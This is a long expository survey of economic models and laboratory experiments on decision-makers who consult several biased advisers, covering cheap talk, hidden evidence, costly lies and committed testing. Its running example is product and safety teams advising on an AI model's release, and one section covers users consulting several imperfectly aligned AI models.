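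If a sceptic searches just as hard as the booster and hides evidence for 1, her suspicions of the two cancel when both are silent, and her belief stays at 1/2. When the truth is 1, the sceptic has nothing he wants to show, so a booster without evidence knows her belief will be 1/2. Finding evidence now gains him only 1/2. Because the sceptic's silence raises her belief in 1, the booster loses less by having no evidence and has less reason to do research.

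The result depends on how difficult the research is. In the table, an expert who wants to succeed with probability x gives up 0.2x² in payoff when research is easy and 0.5x² when it is difficult. Without research, the decision-maker's expected loss is 0.25.

| Who searches | Cheap: chance each succeeds | Cheap: her loss | Dear: chance each succeeds | Dear: her loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One booster | 1.00 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.207 |
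| A booster and a sceptic | 0.63 | 0.094 | 0.25 | 0.188 |
| Two boosters | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.24 | 0.183 |

When research takes little effort, a lone booster finds out everything, because the decision maker would take his silence as proof that the answer is 0. Adding a second expert of either kind makes him less thorough and leaves her worse off. When research takes a lot of effort, the booster does little of it anyway, so she gains more from the second expert's research than she loses from the booster's reduced effort.

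In an earlier version of the work, *Investment in Concealable Information* (2012), Xu and Suen proved that two experts who lean the same way each search less than two who are opposed. Opposition therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it. The general result requires each expert's payoff to rise in proportion to the decision-maker's estimate. An expert who gains only if that estimate passes a threshold might behave differently.

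Letting rivals attack each other's evidence may not help either. Fluet and Lanzi, in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, found that cross-examination without suitable safeguards makes a court's decisions worse. (Whether experts show evidence they already hold is a separate question, which Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) studied for experts who pay a cost to disclose or conceal it.)

The two theories disagree partly because they describe different kinds of research. In the *Advocates* example, the case for wider access and the case for withdrawal come from separate investigations, and someone who favors one side has no reason to investigate the other. In Kartik and colleagues' model, a single search can turn up evidence either way, so even a partisan can learn the whole truth, and others can infer from his silence that he found evidence against his side. Studies of customer demand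 will not reveal whether a model helps people to build weapons, so a developer that wants both answers needs somebody with a reason to look for each. A trial with early users might reveal both benefits and harms, and a product team that had to explain why it reported nothing might run a better trial if no other team were running one.

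## Checkable evidence, costly lies and yes-or-no decisions

In cheap talk, an expert can say anything and nobody can check it. But leaders who hear that a model passed its tests can usually ask for the logs, and an adviser risks more by telling them a large lie than by slightly misstating a figure. Being able to check claims and the greater risk of large lies both change how useful a second expert is.

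### Evidence that experts can hide but not fake

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) assumes that experts can hold evidence back but can't fake it. Suppose the right release is 0.4 on the scale from 0 to 1. The product team can prove that the right release is between 0.4 and 0.6, or that it is exactly 0.4, but not that it is at least 0.5.

Shrewd leaders need only one team. They know that the product team wants a wide release and could have proved the exact answer, so they assume the lowest figure its evidence allows. If the team proves only that the answer is between 0.4 and 0.6, they assume 0.4. Any range the team can prove includes the true figure, so the leaders never assume more than that, and the team may as well prove it exactly. This works even with an extremist, who would tell them nothing in cheap talk.

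However, the leaders must know which way the team leans and that it has the evidence. Suppose the right answer is 0.4. Naive leaders who take evidence at face value would pick the middle of the range, 0.5, which is what a product team with a bias of 0.1 wants. A safety team with the opposite bias protects them. It prefers 0.4 to 0.5, so it will prove that the answer is exactly 0.4. If it tried to get 0.3 by proving "between 0.2 and 0.4", the product team would prove 0.4 instead. The safety team gains by proving the truth whenever the decision is too high, and the product team does whenever it is too low. The leaders therefore reach the right answer without knowing either team's bias, however large the biases are.

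Two teams that both wanted a wider release would have no reason to correct naive leaders who settled slightly too high. Milgrom and Roberts concluded that competition does not generally make up for a listener's naivety, but can when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

### When showing or hiding evidence has a cost

In the example above, both teams have all the evidence and can show it for free. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) drop both assumptions in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*. The right answer in their model is 0 or 1, and the decision-maker estimates the probability that it is 1. Each expert may or may not have found evidence, independently of the others. An expert who has evidence can show it or keep quiet. Silence doesn't prove that an expert is hiding something, because he may have found nothing. Boosters want the decision-maker's estimate to be as high as possible,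 and sceptics want it to be as low as possible.

Showing evidence can be costly because somebody has to prepare it, lawyers have to review it, or rivals may learn from it. Hiding it can be costly too. In January 2015, American regulators fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. The outcome in the model depends on which cost is larger.

Suppose 0 and 1 are equally likely at first, and a booster finds evidence half the time. His evidence by itself would put the probability of 1 anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. He shows strong evidence and hides weak evidence, and the table gives the cutoff between them. The last column adds a second source that reveals the true value half the time and nothing otherwise.

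| Cost to the booster | Weakest evidence he shows, alone | Weakest evidence he shows, with a second source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 for showing | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 for hiding | 0.32 | 0.23 |

In the second row, a lone booster with evidence of 0.52 is indifferent between showing it and keeping quiet. Showing it raises her estimate from 0.42 to 0.52, which just offsets the cost of doing so. A second source would settle the question half the time whatever he does, and he expects her estimate to average 0.52 in those cases. With that source added, his silence lowers her estimate by only 0.05 on average, too little to justify the cost of showing the evidence, so he keeps quiet.

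The third row shows the opposite effect. A lone booster with evidence of 0.32 gains 0.1 by hiding it, because she then assumes it is 0.42. That gain is just enough to offset the penalty for hiding. With a second source, he expects to gain only 0.05 from hiding it, so he shows the evidence.

Kartik and colleagues prove this pattern in general, whether the experts lean the same way or opposite ways. When hiding evidence is costly, the experts' disclosures are *strategic complements*, meaning that the more one discloses, the more the other does. The decision-maker then always gains from a second expert, because he shows her evidence and induces the first to show more. When showing evidence is costly, disclosures are *strategic substitutes*, and each expert discloses less because of the other. When neither is costly, each expert behaves as he would alone, and the decision-maker gains the second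 expert's evidence.

When showing evidence is costly, adding a second expert can leave the decision-maker worse off, even if he has the opposite bias to the first. Suppose a booster finds proof of the answer four times in five and showing it costs him 0.75, while a sceptic finds proof half the time and can show it at no cost. If the booster is alone and shows proof of 1 whenever he has it, his silence lowers her estimate to 1/6. Showing proof of 1 therefore raises her estimate by 0.83, which is more than it costs him. This is her best case with the booster alone, because there is also an equilibrium in which he never shows anything. If the sceptic is also consulted, his silence counts in favour of 1, because he would have shown proof of 0. Her estimate when both are silent is then 0.29, so proof of 1 would raise it by only 0.71, and the booster stops showing it. Her expected squared error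 doubles, from 0.083 to 0.167.

Lowering the cost of showing evidence can also hurt the decision-maker. It makes each expert more willing to disclose, which gives the other less reason to do so. These results require the experts' findings to be independent and their payoffs to rise in proportion to her estimate, but independence doesn't cause the harm. Kartik and colleagues note that Emons and Fluet (2019) found that the decision-maker sometimes gains by barring one of two opposed experts who have identical evidence and face a cost of showing it.

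An organisation that wants a second expert to improve the first one's advice should look at what happens to experts who withhold information. If it punishes them for withholding bad results, more advisers are better. If a written case takes weeks to prepare and nobody follows up when one doesn't arrive, adding an adviser may leave the organisation with less information.

### When the choice is yes or no

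Sometimes a release decision is only about whether to launch. Let θ now be the leaders' gain from a launch, as they would judge it with full information. They want to launch only when θ is above 0. Suppose the product team wants to launch whenever θ is above −0.4, and the safety team only when it is above 0.2.

*A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) uses cheap talk as one benchmark for such a choice. Each team recommends what it prefers. If both say "launch", θ is above 0.2 and the leaders should launch. If both say "hold", θ is below −0.4 and they should hold back. If the teams disagree, the leaders know only that θ lies between −0.4 and 0.2. If every value from −1 to 1 is equally likely, θ averages −0.1 when the teams disagree, so the leaders hold back.

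The leaders' loss from a wrong decision is the distance between θ and 0. Their expected loss is 0.25 with no advice, 0.04 with advice from the product team alone, and 0.01 with advice from either the safety team alone or both teams. Adding the product team to the safety team doesn't reduce the loss because the leaders side with the safety team whenever the two disagree.

No other cheap-talk equilibrium does better. Suppose the leaders launched when θ was 0.1 but not when it was −0.1. At −0.1, the product team would want to send the message it sends at 0.1. To deter this, the leaders must not launch when they hear that message together with the safety team's message for −0.1. But then the safety team can block the launch at 0.1 by sending its message for −0.1. So the leaders must make the same decision throughout the range in which the teams disagree.

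This differs sharply from the results for a sliding scale, where two moderately biased and opposed experts could reveal almost everything. The self-serving test worked there because an expert who wanted a slightly wider release still disliked one that was far too wide. A yes-or-no choice has no option that goes too far in an expert's preferred direction. Sanesi and Vaccari add that a more biased second expert never helps in this benchmark, since a more biased safety team only widens the range of disagreement.

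Their other benchmark is checkable evidence, with which two opposed experts always produce the right decision. The product team can prove that θ is above 0 when it is, and the safety team can prove that θ is below 0 when it is. If the leaders consult only the product team, they can make the wrong decision only when θ is between −0.4 and 0, where the team wants to launch but the leaders would not if they knew θ.

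### When larger lies cost more

Most real reports fall between these benchmarks. An expert can misstate the facts, but a large misstatement is more likely to ruin his reputation or get him taken to court. In Sanesi and Vaccari's main model, each expert knows the state and reports a figure for it. Lying lowers his payoff, and a larger lie lowers it more.

In one of their examples, the state θ follows a normal distribution around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The booster gains θ + 1 from a yes, so he wants one whenever θ is above −1. Lying lowers his payoff by the square of the gap between his report and θ. Suppose the decision-maker says yes only to reports of at least 0.39. In state −0.39, a yes is worth 0.61 to him, and reporting 0.39 lowers his payoff by 0.78² ≈ 0.61. In lower states the lie isn't worth telling, so he reports the truth and she says no. In every state from −0.39 to 0.39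 he reports 0.39. Those states average 0, so on average she neither gains nor loses by saying yes to that report.

She could also be harder to persuade:

| Report she insists on | States in which she wrongly says yes | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | −0.39 to 0 | 0.029 |
| 0.70 | −0.20 to 0 | 0.008 |
| 0.80 | −0.13 to 0 | 0.003 |
| 1.00 | none | 0 |

If she insists on a report of 1, a booster in any state below 0 would lose more by lying than he would gain from a yes, so she never makes a mistake. In state 0.5 the right answer is yes, but he has to claim 1 to get it, and that lie lowers his payoff by 0.25. All of these are equilibria, so a decision-maker who is hard enough to persuade learns everything she needs from one biased expert.

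The decision maker now also consults a sceptic, who is the booster's mirror image and wants a no whenever θ is below 1. The two experts report at the same time. In this symmetric case, she sides with whichever expert reports the figure further from 0.

In states below −0.39, the sceptic can tell the truth, because outbidding him would cost the booster more than a yes is worth. In states above 0.39, the booster can tell the truth, because outbidding the booster would cost the sceptic more than a no is worth. Both experts are therefore honest outside the range from −0.39 to 0.39 and sometimes lie inside it.

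In state −0.2, the right answer is no. If the sceptic always reported −0.2, the booster could win by claiming 0.21. That lie would lower the booster's payoff by about 0.17, but winning would raise it by 0.8. So the sceptic often exaggerates to protect himself. If he always exaggerated by enough to be safe, the booster would stop lying, and the sceptic would be lowering his own payoff with lies he didn't need. In equilibrium, neither is predictable: the sceptic exaggerates four times in five and the booster lies one time in five, so the expert whose side is right does most of the lying.

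| State | Right answer | How often she says yes, booster alone | How often she says yes, both experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | no | never | never |
| −0.2 | no | always | 14% |
| −0.1 | no | always | 29% |
| 0.1 | yes | always | 71% |
| 0.2 | yes | always | 86% |
| 0.4 | yes | always | always |

The sceptic prevents most of the wrong launches but causes some wrong refusals. The decision-maker's expected loss falls from 0.029 to about 0.006. She could do better by consulting the booster alone and launching only if he reports 0.75 or more.

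### Which equilibria to compare

Whether a second expert helps therefore depends on how hard the decision maker is to persuade when there is only one. Sanesi and Vaccari found that the equilibria in every row of the single-expert table pass the usual tests for ruling out implausible equilibria. They then proposed their own test, the *skeptical-envelope* criterion, which they apply in the same way to one expert and to two.

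It has three parts. First, given the reports she hears, the decision-maker considers only states in which neither expert would be lying against his own interest or telling a lie that costs more than it could gain him. Second, a higher report from either expert makes yes look better to her. Third, if an expert uses the same figure in many different states, such as the 0.39 above, his frequent use of it does not make it more convincing to her than the figures next to it. If those neighbouring figures differ in how convincing they are, she gives it the reading that suits the expert least.

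Suppose she insists on a report of 1. When she hears it, she expects to gain from a yes, because every state in which the booster reports 1 is above 0. By the third part, a report of 0.99 must then persuade her too, so he will report 0.99 and save some of the cost. The same argument applies to any report at which she strictly gains from a yes, and it stops only at 0.39, where she breaks even.

Despite its name, the criterion selects the equilibrium in which a lone booster can persuade her most easily. With two experts, it selects the equilibrium in the table above. In that equilibrium, her response can't jump at a single figure, because she judges pairs of reports, and neighbouring pairs always connect one side of the jump to the other.

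The comparison is fair in that the criterion applies the same rule to both cases, but the criterion also largely determines the answer. A leadership that refuses to approve anything without an overwhelming case is not obviously unreasonable, and by Sanesi and Vaccari's own results it may do better with one team than with two. They say that their conclusions depend on the criterion.

### When the second expert helps

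Under this criterion, an equal and opposite second expert always helps the decision-maker. A second expert with the same size of bias but a higher cost of lying than the first also helps, at least when costs are quadratic, as in the example.

The more general result holds however biased the sceptic is. As lying becomes more costly for him, the decision maker eventually does better with both experts than with the booster alone, and her remaining mistakes shrink towards zero. A sceptic with a high cost of lying makes few false claims, but his honest report still makes the booster's lies more costly. If she was already hard to persuade, the sceptic's lies have to be more costly before adding him helps, and no single cost is high enough for every such case.

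There is no matching result for bias. Sanesi and Vaccari found that a more biased sceptic changes how strong a report must be to outweigh the booster's, but this can make the decision-maker's choices better or worse. So for a yes-or-no decision with costly lies, a second adviser who would suffer for misleading the decision-maker seems more useful than one who strongly disagrees with the first.

Costly lies also rule out babbling, the equilibrium in which reports carry no information and the decision maker ignores them, which always exists in cheap talk. If lies are costly and she ignores an expert, he tells the truth to avoid the penalty for lying. His report is then worth reading, so ignoring him is no longer an equilibrium.

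With three or more experts who all know the state, full honesty becomes possible. If all but one report the same figure, the decision maker can believe it and disregard the outlier. No single expert can then change the decision maker's mind, so each tells the truth to avoid the cost of lying. Sanesi and Vaccari show only that this equilibrium exists. It does not follow from their criterion, and experts who lean the same way might agree on a false figure.

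A better decision for the decision maker may be worse for the group. In another of their examples, the booster wants a yes above −0.8, the sceptic wants one above 0.1, and lying costs are high. If she consults only the booster, he misleads her only between −0.1 and 0. In those states, the three people's combined gains from a yes are 0.022 and the booster's lying costs are 0.019, so the group does slightly better than if she always decided correctly. This counts against consulting a second expert only if anybody else should care about the booster's gains.

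### Experts who commit before they know

An expert may also commit to a test before he learns the state, as when a laboratory registers a test plan and promises to publish the results whatever they are. Economists call this *Bayesian persuasion*. The expert can design the test to suit himself, but he can't hide or alter the results. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, studied what happens when several experts with different aims commit at the same time.

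*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) uses a courtroom example to show why it matters whether the experts know about each other. A defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and she acquits if guilt and innocence are equally likely. The prosecutor always prefers a conviction, and the defence lawyer always prefers an acquittal.

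If each lawyer plans as though he were the only one, the prosecutor provides no evidence, because the judge would convict on what she already knows. The defence lawyer arranges a test that clears every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. A defendant who passes is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and the judge acquits him. Her expected payoff is 5/3, compared with 2 if she always knew the truth. She would also get 5/3 by convicting everybody, so the two lawyers together have given her no useful information.

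The outcome changes if each lawyer expects the other to respond. Either can add information but cannot take back what the other has revealed. If the judge is about to convict without being certain of guilt, another test cannot hurt the defence lawyer's case and might help it. The same is true for the prosecutor if she is about to acquit with any doubt. One of the lawyers therefore has a reason to keep testing until the judge knows the truth, so in equilibrium she learns it.

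The lawyers here disagree about every verdict, as the product and safety teams did throughout their range of disagreement. With cheap talk, this conflict made the teams' advice useless in that range. When the lawyers can commit to tests that they don't control afterwards, the same conflict leads them to reveal all their information.

### A user who consults several misaligned AI models

Collina and colleagues apply this idea to a person who consults AI models from several companies. No company's aims match hers, and each trains its model to serve its own. Collina and colleagues treat a released model as a commitment, because its weights fix in advance how it will answer. The user knows how each model behaves, talks to the models and then acts.

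The central condition is that the decision-maker's interests are approximately a weighted average of the companies' interests. One of the paper's examples is a doctor who consults models sponsored by drug manufacturers. Each model's objective combines patients' recovery with sales of its sponsor's drugs. One sponsor's extra sale is another's lost sale, so if all the sponsors' models take part, the biases cancel out in the average, leaving the doctor's own aim of helping patients recover.

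Opposing biases on a single scale always meet this condition. With squared losses and biases of plus and minus 1/12, the plain average of the two experts' losses equals the decision-maker's loss plus a constant. In the launch example, the condition holds when the product team gets a weight of one third and the safety team two thirds. Two experts who lean the same way never meet it exactly.

When a decision has two aspects, two experts with opposing biases are usually not enough to meet the condition that some weighted average of the biases is zero. For example, no weighted average of (2, −1) and (−1, 2) is zero, although these biases allow full revelation in Battaglini's cheap-talk model. Adding a third expert with a bias of (−1, −1) would meet the condition, with equal weights on all three.

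To prove this, suppose one of the companies switched to a fully helpful model, one that told the user everything she needed. In equilibrium no company gains by doing this, so the weighted average of the companies' gains from such a switch can't be positive. That average is approximately the user's own gain, so she can't be much worse off in equilibrium than with the helpful model. She doesn't need to know the weights.

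This gives three guarantees. Utilities range from 0 to 1, and ε is the largest error from treating her interests as the weighted average.

- If one perfectly aligned model could teach her the best action exactly, then in every equilibrium she gets within 2ε of what that model would give her.
- If such a model could only teach her roughly how good each action is, she still does nearly as well, provided that she reports her beliefs honestly throughout the conversation and chooses better actions more often but not always. Her information and the models' must also overlap in a particular way.
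- If she tests all the models first and then uses only the best one, she again gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned model would give her. This needs no assumption about who knows what.

The second guarantee is of little practical use as it stands. For a choice between two actions, the bound requires about 600 trillion rounds of conversation before the user's estimates are within a tenth of the scale with 99 per cent confidence. The third is the most practical, since companies test several models before signing with one supplier. It assumes that each AI company cares about what the user ends up doing, even if she uses a rival's model.

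Collina and colleagues tested whether the central condition is plausible. In one experiment, they had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini score 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset under a prompt that stood for the user. They then made 100 reworded versions of the prompt to stand for imperfectly aligned models. The best weighted combination of the 100 had a squared error about 52 per cent lower than the best single one. In a second experiment, the target was people's average ratings of films, and the best combination cut the error by 71 per cent, or 75 per cent if the weights did not have to add up to 1. The weights matter, because a plain average did worse than the best single model on the films.

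They also compared real people's answers to American opinion polls with those of nine language models. Weighted combinations of the models again came closer to individual people's answers than any single model did, and adding more models generally improved the match.

These experiments support the idea that a mixture can come closer to a user than any of its parts. They are weaker evidence for the guarantees because they measured average error, and the guarantees depend on the worst error over every action and state. In the moral scenarios, the same language model played both the user and the advisers, with a slightly different prompt for the user, which probably made the user easy to match.

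Separate simulations tested the third guarantee directly, with up to five or six models competing for a user. Her payoff never fell below the predicted floor. It sometimes matched the floor exactly but was higher in most cases. Adding a second model usually improved her payoff significantly.

Collina and colleagues call their analysis highly stylised. It requires the companies to find an equilibrium of a very complicated game, and the user to draw the right conclusions from all the models' answers. The researchers also expect the assumption of commitment to weaken as AI agents begin to remember past interactions and adapt to the people they deal with. If an adviser can change how it answers after it sees the facts, its answers are cheap talk again.

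## Laboratory experiments with two advisers

The theory mostly compares the best equilibria and gives little indication of whether people would find them. Laboratory experiments can test this, because the experimenter knows the state and creates the biases by paying subjects according to how close the decision comes to a target. In most experiments with two advisers, a computer draws a state and shows it to both advisers, who send messages to a third subject. The third subject sees only the messages and chooses an action. Everyone then learns what happened, and a new round begins.

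### Whether two advisers tell more than one

Battaglini and colleagues had 320 students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology play the game of two committee members and a legislature. On a scale from 0 to 1, the booster and the sceptic each had a bias of 0.1 in some sessions and 0.2 in others. Students kept the same role for 30 rounds but met new partners each round. Some groups played under the open rule and others under the closed rule, where the booster made the proposal and the status quo was 1/2. A third set had only one adviser.

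| Bias | Who advises | Subjects | Loss in Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium | Loss in Krishna and Morgan's | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | one adviser | 40 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.013 |
| 0.1 | two, open rule | 60 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.009 |
| 0.1 | two, closed rule | 60 | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.013 |
| 0.2 | one adviser | 40 | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0.038 |
| 0.2 | two, open rule | 60 | 0.043 | 0 | 0.031 |
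| 0.2 | two, closed rule | 60 | 0.019 | 0.011 | 0.037 |

(For one adviser, both columns give the loss in the most informative equilibrium.)

With a bias of 0.1, a second adviser under the open rule should have cut the loss by at least five sixths. The loss fell by only 30 per cent, and by 20 per cent with a bias of 0.2. Neither reduction was statistically significant. One reason is that lone advisers revealed far more than the theory allows, which left the second adviser less to add. Experimenters call this *overcommunication* and often find it with one adviser. A common explanation is that people dislike lying.

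The second adviser may still have helped. The test compared only four averages from groups with two advisers to four from groups with one. With a bias of 0.1, the averages for a lone adviser ranged from 0.009 to 0.021, so the test could easily have missed a real improvement of 30 per cent. But Minozzi and Woon's 2019 experiment, in which the advisers spoke in turn, also found no gain from the second one. *Cheap talk games with two-senders and different modes of communication* (Bayindir and colleagues, 2021) found no significant overcommunication with two advisers, whether they spoke together or in turn, according to *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets* (Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, 2024).

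Two advisers did clearly better than one when the decision had two aspects. In *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Lai, Lim and Wang (2015) tested a small version of Battaglini's construction with 492 students at National Taiwan University. The state was left or right and also up or down, with all four combinations equally likely. The decision-maker earned 50 points for matching both parts. Each adviser earned 20 points for a match, but would have earned 50 or 60 if the decision-maker had made a particular wrong choice.

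The first adviser usually agreed with the decision-maker about left or right, and the second about up or down. In equilibrium, she believes each adviser only about the part of the decision on which he agrees with her, and she always chooses correctly. In one version of the experiment, each adviser had a state in which his preferred action differed from hers on both parts. In another, this partial agreement held in every state.

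| Version | Subjects | Right choices predicted | Right choices measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser, with an awkward state | 46 | 50% | 39% |
| Two advisers, with awkward states | 66 | 100% | 48% |
| One adviser, no awkward state | 56 | 50% | 45% |
| Two advisers, no awkward states | 72 | 100% | 73% |
| Two advisers, with awkward states, each speaking only about his own part | 63 | 100% | 84% |

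The measured figures cover the last 30 of 50 rounds. Guessing would give 25 per cent. The second adviser helped significantly in both comparisons, but much more when there were no awkward states.

In his awkward state, the first adviser recommended his own favourite action 47 per cent of the time. In equilibrium, this lie would earn him nothing, because the decision maker would follow his advice only on left or right and the other adviser's on up or down. But when he said "right, up" and the other said "left, down", she chose "right, down" only 52 per cent of the time. She gave the first adviser his favourite action 33 per cent of the time, so lying earned him about as much as honesty.

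When each adviser could speak only about his own part (last row of the table), the advisers were honest in the awkward states 79 to 89 per cent of the time, up from 33 to 43 per cent. Their messages could no longer contradict each other, and the decision-makers followed them at least 91 per cent of the time. In this game, the restriction helped more than removing the awkward states.

In an experiment by Albertazzi and colleagues, the computer drew a whole number between −100 and 100, and the decision-maker had to guess whether it was positive or negative. One adviser always wanted her to say "positive" and the other "negative". Each could misreport the number, but lying was costly, and larger lies cost more. The experiment compared a condition in which both advisers reported with one in which one reported and the other only watched. The theory has equilibria in which she is always right,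 whether one adviser reports or both do.

On average, her decisions were no better with two advisers. The pair spent about twice as much on lies as a lone adviser, and each adviser changed her mind less often, so the three players earned less in total. Sanesi and Vaccari's criterion, by contrast, implies that an equal and opposite second expert always helps. The experiment isn't an exact test of their model, because each adviser wanted the same answer whatever the number was.

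Competition between advisers was more useful when they could withhold facts but not misstate them. Albertazzi and colleagues report that Sheth (2021) found that competition made advisers disclose significantly more and left decision-makers better off, though they still withheld some information.

### How far advisers exaggerate

In the committee experiment's open-rule sessions, the booster's figure was above the truth and the sceptic's below it in more than 95 per cent of rounds. Battaglini and colleagues found that the two reports were on average 0.48 apart with biases of 0.1, and 0.75 apart with biases of 0.2. If each adviser had asked for the outcome he wanted, the gaps would have been at most 0.2 and 0.4. With the larger biases, some boosters reported 1 when the truth was just above 0.2, and some sceptics reported 0 when it was almost 0.7.

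Decision-makers encouraged this by choosing close to the average of the two reports, which rewards exaggeration. If both advisers respond optimally to a decision-maker who averages their reports, her expected loss is b² − 4b³/3, which is 0.009 with biases of 0.1 and 0.029 with biases of 0.2. The measured losses of 0.009 and 0.031 are closer to these figures than to the losses in either equilibrium in the table.

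But the advisers exaggerated less than this calculation assumes. Under its assumptions, their reports would have been 0.68 and 0.82 apart on average. The close match in losses is therefore partly luck, and some of the measured loss probably came from erratic choices.

Advisers also conveyed more information than theory predicted when their biases were private. In Minozzi and Woon (2016), *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, two advisers reported at the same time on a single scale, and each knew only his own bias. In theory, an adviser in this position can jam his opponent by sending a message that leaves the listener unsure which of them told the truth. The equilibrium predictions did poorly. Advisers consistently exaggerated, and they did so more as the rounds went on, and communication unravelled.

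Minozzi and Woon call this naive exaggeration. Their subjects knew they had to exaggerate, but they responded too little to their own biases and to their opponents' past behaviour. Models of people who reason only a few steps ahead, or who learn from experience, explained only part of the pattern. Albertazzi and colleagues describe the outcome as close to full revelation, a more optimistic reading than that of Minozzi and Woon, who emphasise unravelling. The two descriptions may be compatible, since a listener who knows how much to discount an exaggerated report can still learn from it, unless advisers give the same extreme figure in many different states.

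Whether having an opponent makes an adviser exaggerate more is less clear. In the experiment with costly lies, each adviser spent about as much on lying when he had a rival as when he was alone. Agranov, Dasgupta and Schotter (2022) found in *Trust Me* that competition led to far more lying and that listeners failed to notice. But their advisers were sellers describing their own products, so listeners could not use one seller's claim to check another's.

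### What listeners do with two reports

A decision-maker who hears two exaggerated reports can often work out the truth if she knows both biases. Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, tested whether people do this with 249 students at New York University. The truth was a pair of points, one on each of two circles marked in degrees. Circles have no ends, so they avoid the problem that Ambrus and Takahashi found with bounded scales. The decision-maker earned $20 in a round for choosing both points exactly and lost $8 for every 45 degrees of error, with a minimum of $5. The advisers were paid on the same scale but had different targets.

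Each adviser's target was about 60 degrees from the truth, in a direction that varied by treatment. Full revelation was an equilibrium in every treatment. The table reports success on a scale where 0 is what the decision-maker would get with no information and 100 is perfect accuracy.

| First adviser's bias on the two circles | Second adviser's bias | Success measured | Best possible, treating each circle separately | Best possible, using both together |
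|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, 60° | 60°, 0° | 77 | same as using both | not reported here |
| −30°, 50° | 50°, 30° | 56 | 75 | 81 |
| −45°, 45° | 45°, 45° | 39 | 59 | 72 |

In the first row's treatment, each adviser is unbiased on one circle, so the decision-maker only has to follow each adviser on that circle. Many did, and in the last five rounds 58 of 240 choices were exactly right, with 129,600 pairs to choose from. In the other two treatments, only one choice in 665 was exactly right.

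In those treatments, she has to use the reports about one circle to interpret the reports about the other. For example, with the biases in the last row, the truth might be 100° on the first circle and 200° on the second. The first adviser exaggerates by exactly his bias and reports 55° and 245°. The second exaggerates by twice his bias and reports 190° and 290°. The average report on the first circle is 122.5°, which is too high because the second adviser exaggerated more. She can infer this from the second circle, where both advisers are biased the same way but the second adviser's report is 45° higher. Subtracting half of that gap from 122.5° gives 100°. Similarly, subtracting half of the 135° gap on the first circle from the average report on the second gives 200°.

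Vespa and Wilson found no sign that subjects made this adjustment. Subjects handled each circle separately, but in reasonable ways. Where the advisers had opposing biases, most decision-makers averaged the reports and gave more weight to the less biased adviser. Where both were biased in the same direction, more than half took the less exaggerated report and subtracted a fixed amount, often about the size of the bias. In the example, this would give 122.5° and 200°.

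The failure to connect the circles explains only part of the poor results. Given what the advisers actually reported in the last treatment, the best rule that treated the circles separately would have scored 59, and the best rule that combined them would have scored 72. Subjects scored 39, so they lost more by applying the simpler approach badly than by choosing it. The circular shape may have caused some of their errors, because it allows a mistake that is impossible on an ordinary scale. In 28 per cent of cases in that treatment, subjects placed their choice on the wrong arc between two reports, which put it very far from the truth.

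Lai and colleagues also tried a version in which one adviser's honest answer concerned a diagonal, such as "left and up, or right and down". Decision-makers were right 46 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent in the ordinary version. When the advisers could send only the relevant message, decision-makers were right 84 per cent of the time in both versions. People can apparently combine answers to an unnatural question when there are four possibilities and the advisers' messages fit together.

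On a single scale, conflicting reports may lead decision-makers to give up and choose an action near the midpoint, which Battaglini and colleagues call the *confusion effect*. With two advisers and biases of 0.2, decision-makers chose an action within 0.005 of the midpoint in 10.7 per cent of rounds, although the state was that close in only 0.5 per cent. They did so significantly more often than decision-makers with one adviser, but with biases of 0.1 the difference was not significant.

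Some of these choices may not reflect confusion. When the booster says 1 and the sceptic says 0, the midpoint is the average of their reports, but it is also a sensible choice if each adviser gives the same report across a wide range of states. In rounds where the advisers did this, they had withheld the information, so a cleverer listener could not have recovered it.

### Equilibria that people did not reach

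The students did not come close to full revelation, which is Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium under the open rule. Raising the biases from 0.1 to 0.2 more than tripled the decision-maker's loss, and honest reports almost disappeared. Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium, in which she ignores contradictory reports, fits the results better overall. It correctly predicts that larger biases hurt her and that she often chooses the midpoint when the state is in the middle of the scale. But it also predicts that the advisers agree when the state is near either end, and the advisers in the experiment contradicted each other almost everywhere on the scale.

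The closed-rule sessions also fit Gilligan and Krehbiel's model better than Krishna and Morgan's. In Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium, the decision-maker often gets her ideal action. Battaglini and colleagues found that, with biases of 0.1, she got it in only 3 per cent of rounds, while the booster got his in about 60 per cent. With biases of 0.2, the figures were 2 and 37 per cent, and most of the remaining rounds ended in the status quo. Decisions therefore tilted towards the booster, as Gilligan and Krehbiel predicted.

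The results did not support their other prediction, that the closed rule brings out more information. With biases of 0.2, the closed rule should have halved the decision-maker's loss, but the loss was slightly higher than under the open rule. The closed rule worked better when the sceptic could name a range instead of a single figure. With biases of 0.1, the loss was then 0.0075, significantly below the 0.013 with a lone adviser. With biases of 0.2, the improvement was small and not significant.

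Lai and colleagues tested whether people hold the strange beliefs that some equilibria require. They took the game in which each adviser speaks only about his own part and removed the state "right and down", leaving three states. If one adviser says "right" and the other says "down", the decision-maker knows that somebody has lied. Full revelation is still an equilibrium, but only if she responds by choosing "left, up", which contradicts both advisers, at least 80 per cent of the time.

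The 66 subjects in this version did not play that way. Decision-makers chose "left, up" 21 per cent of the time, and none of them named it when asked to guess the state behind these two messages. They usually believed one of the advisers, which made lying worthwhile. The first adviser told the truth 40 per cent of the time in the state where he was most tempted to lie, compared with 89 per cent in the game with four states. The share of rounds with honest messages and the right choice fell from 84 to 50 per cent.

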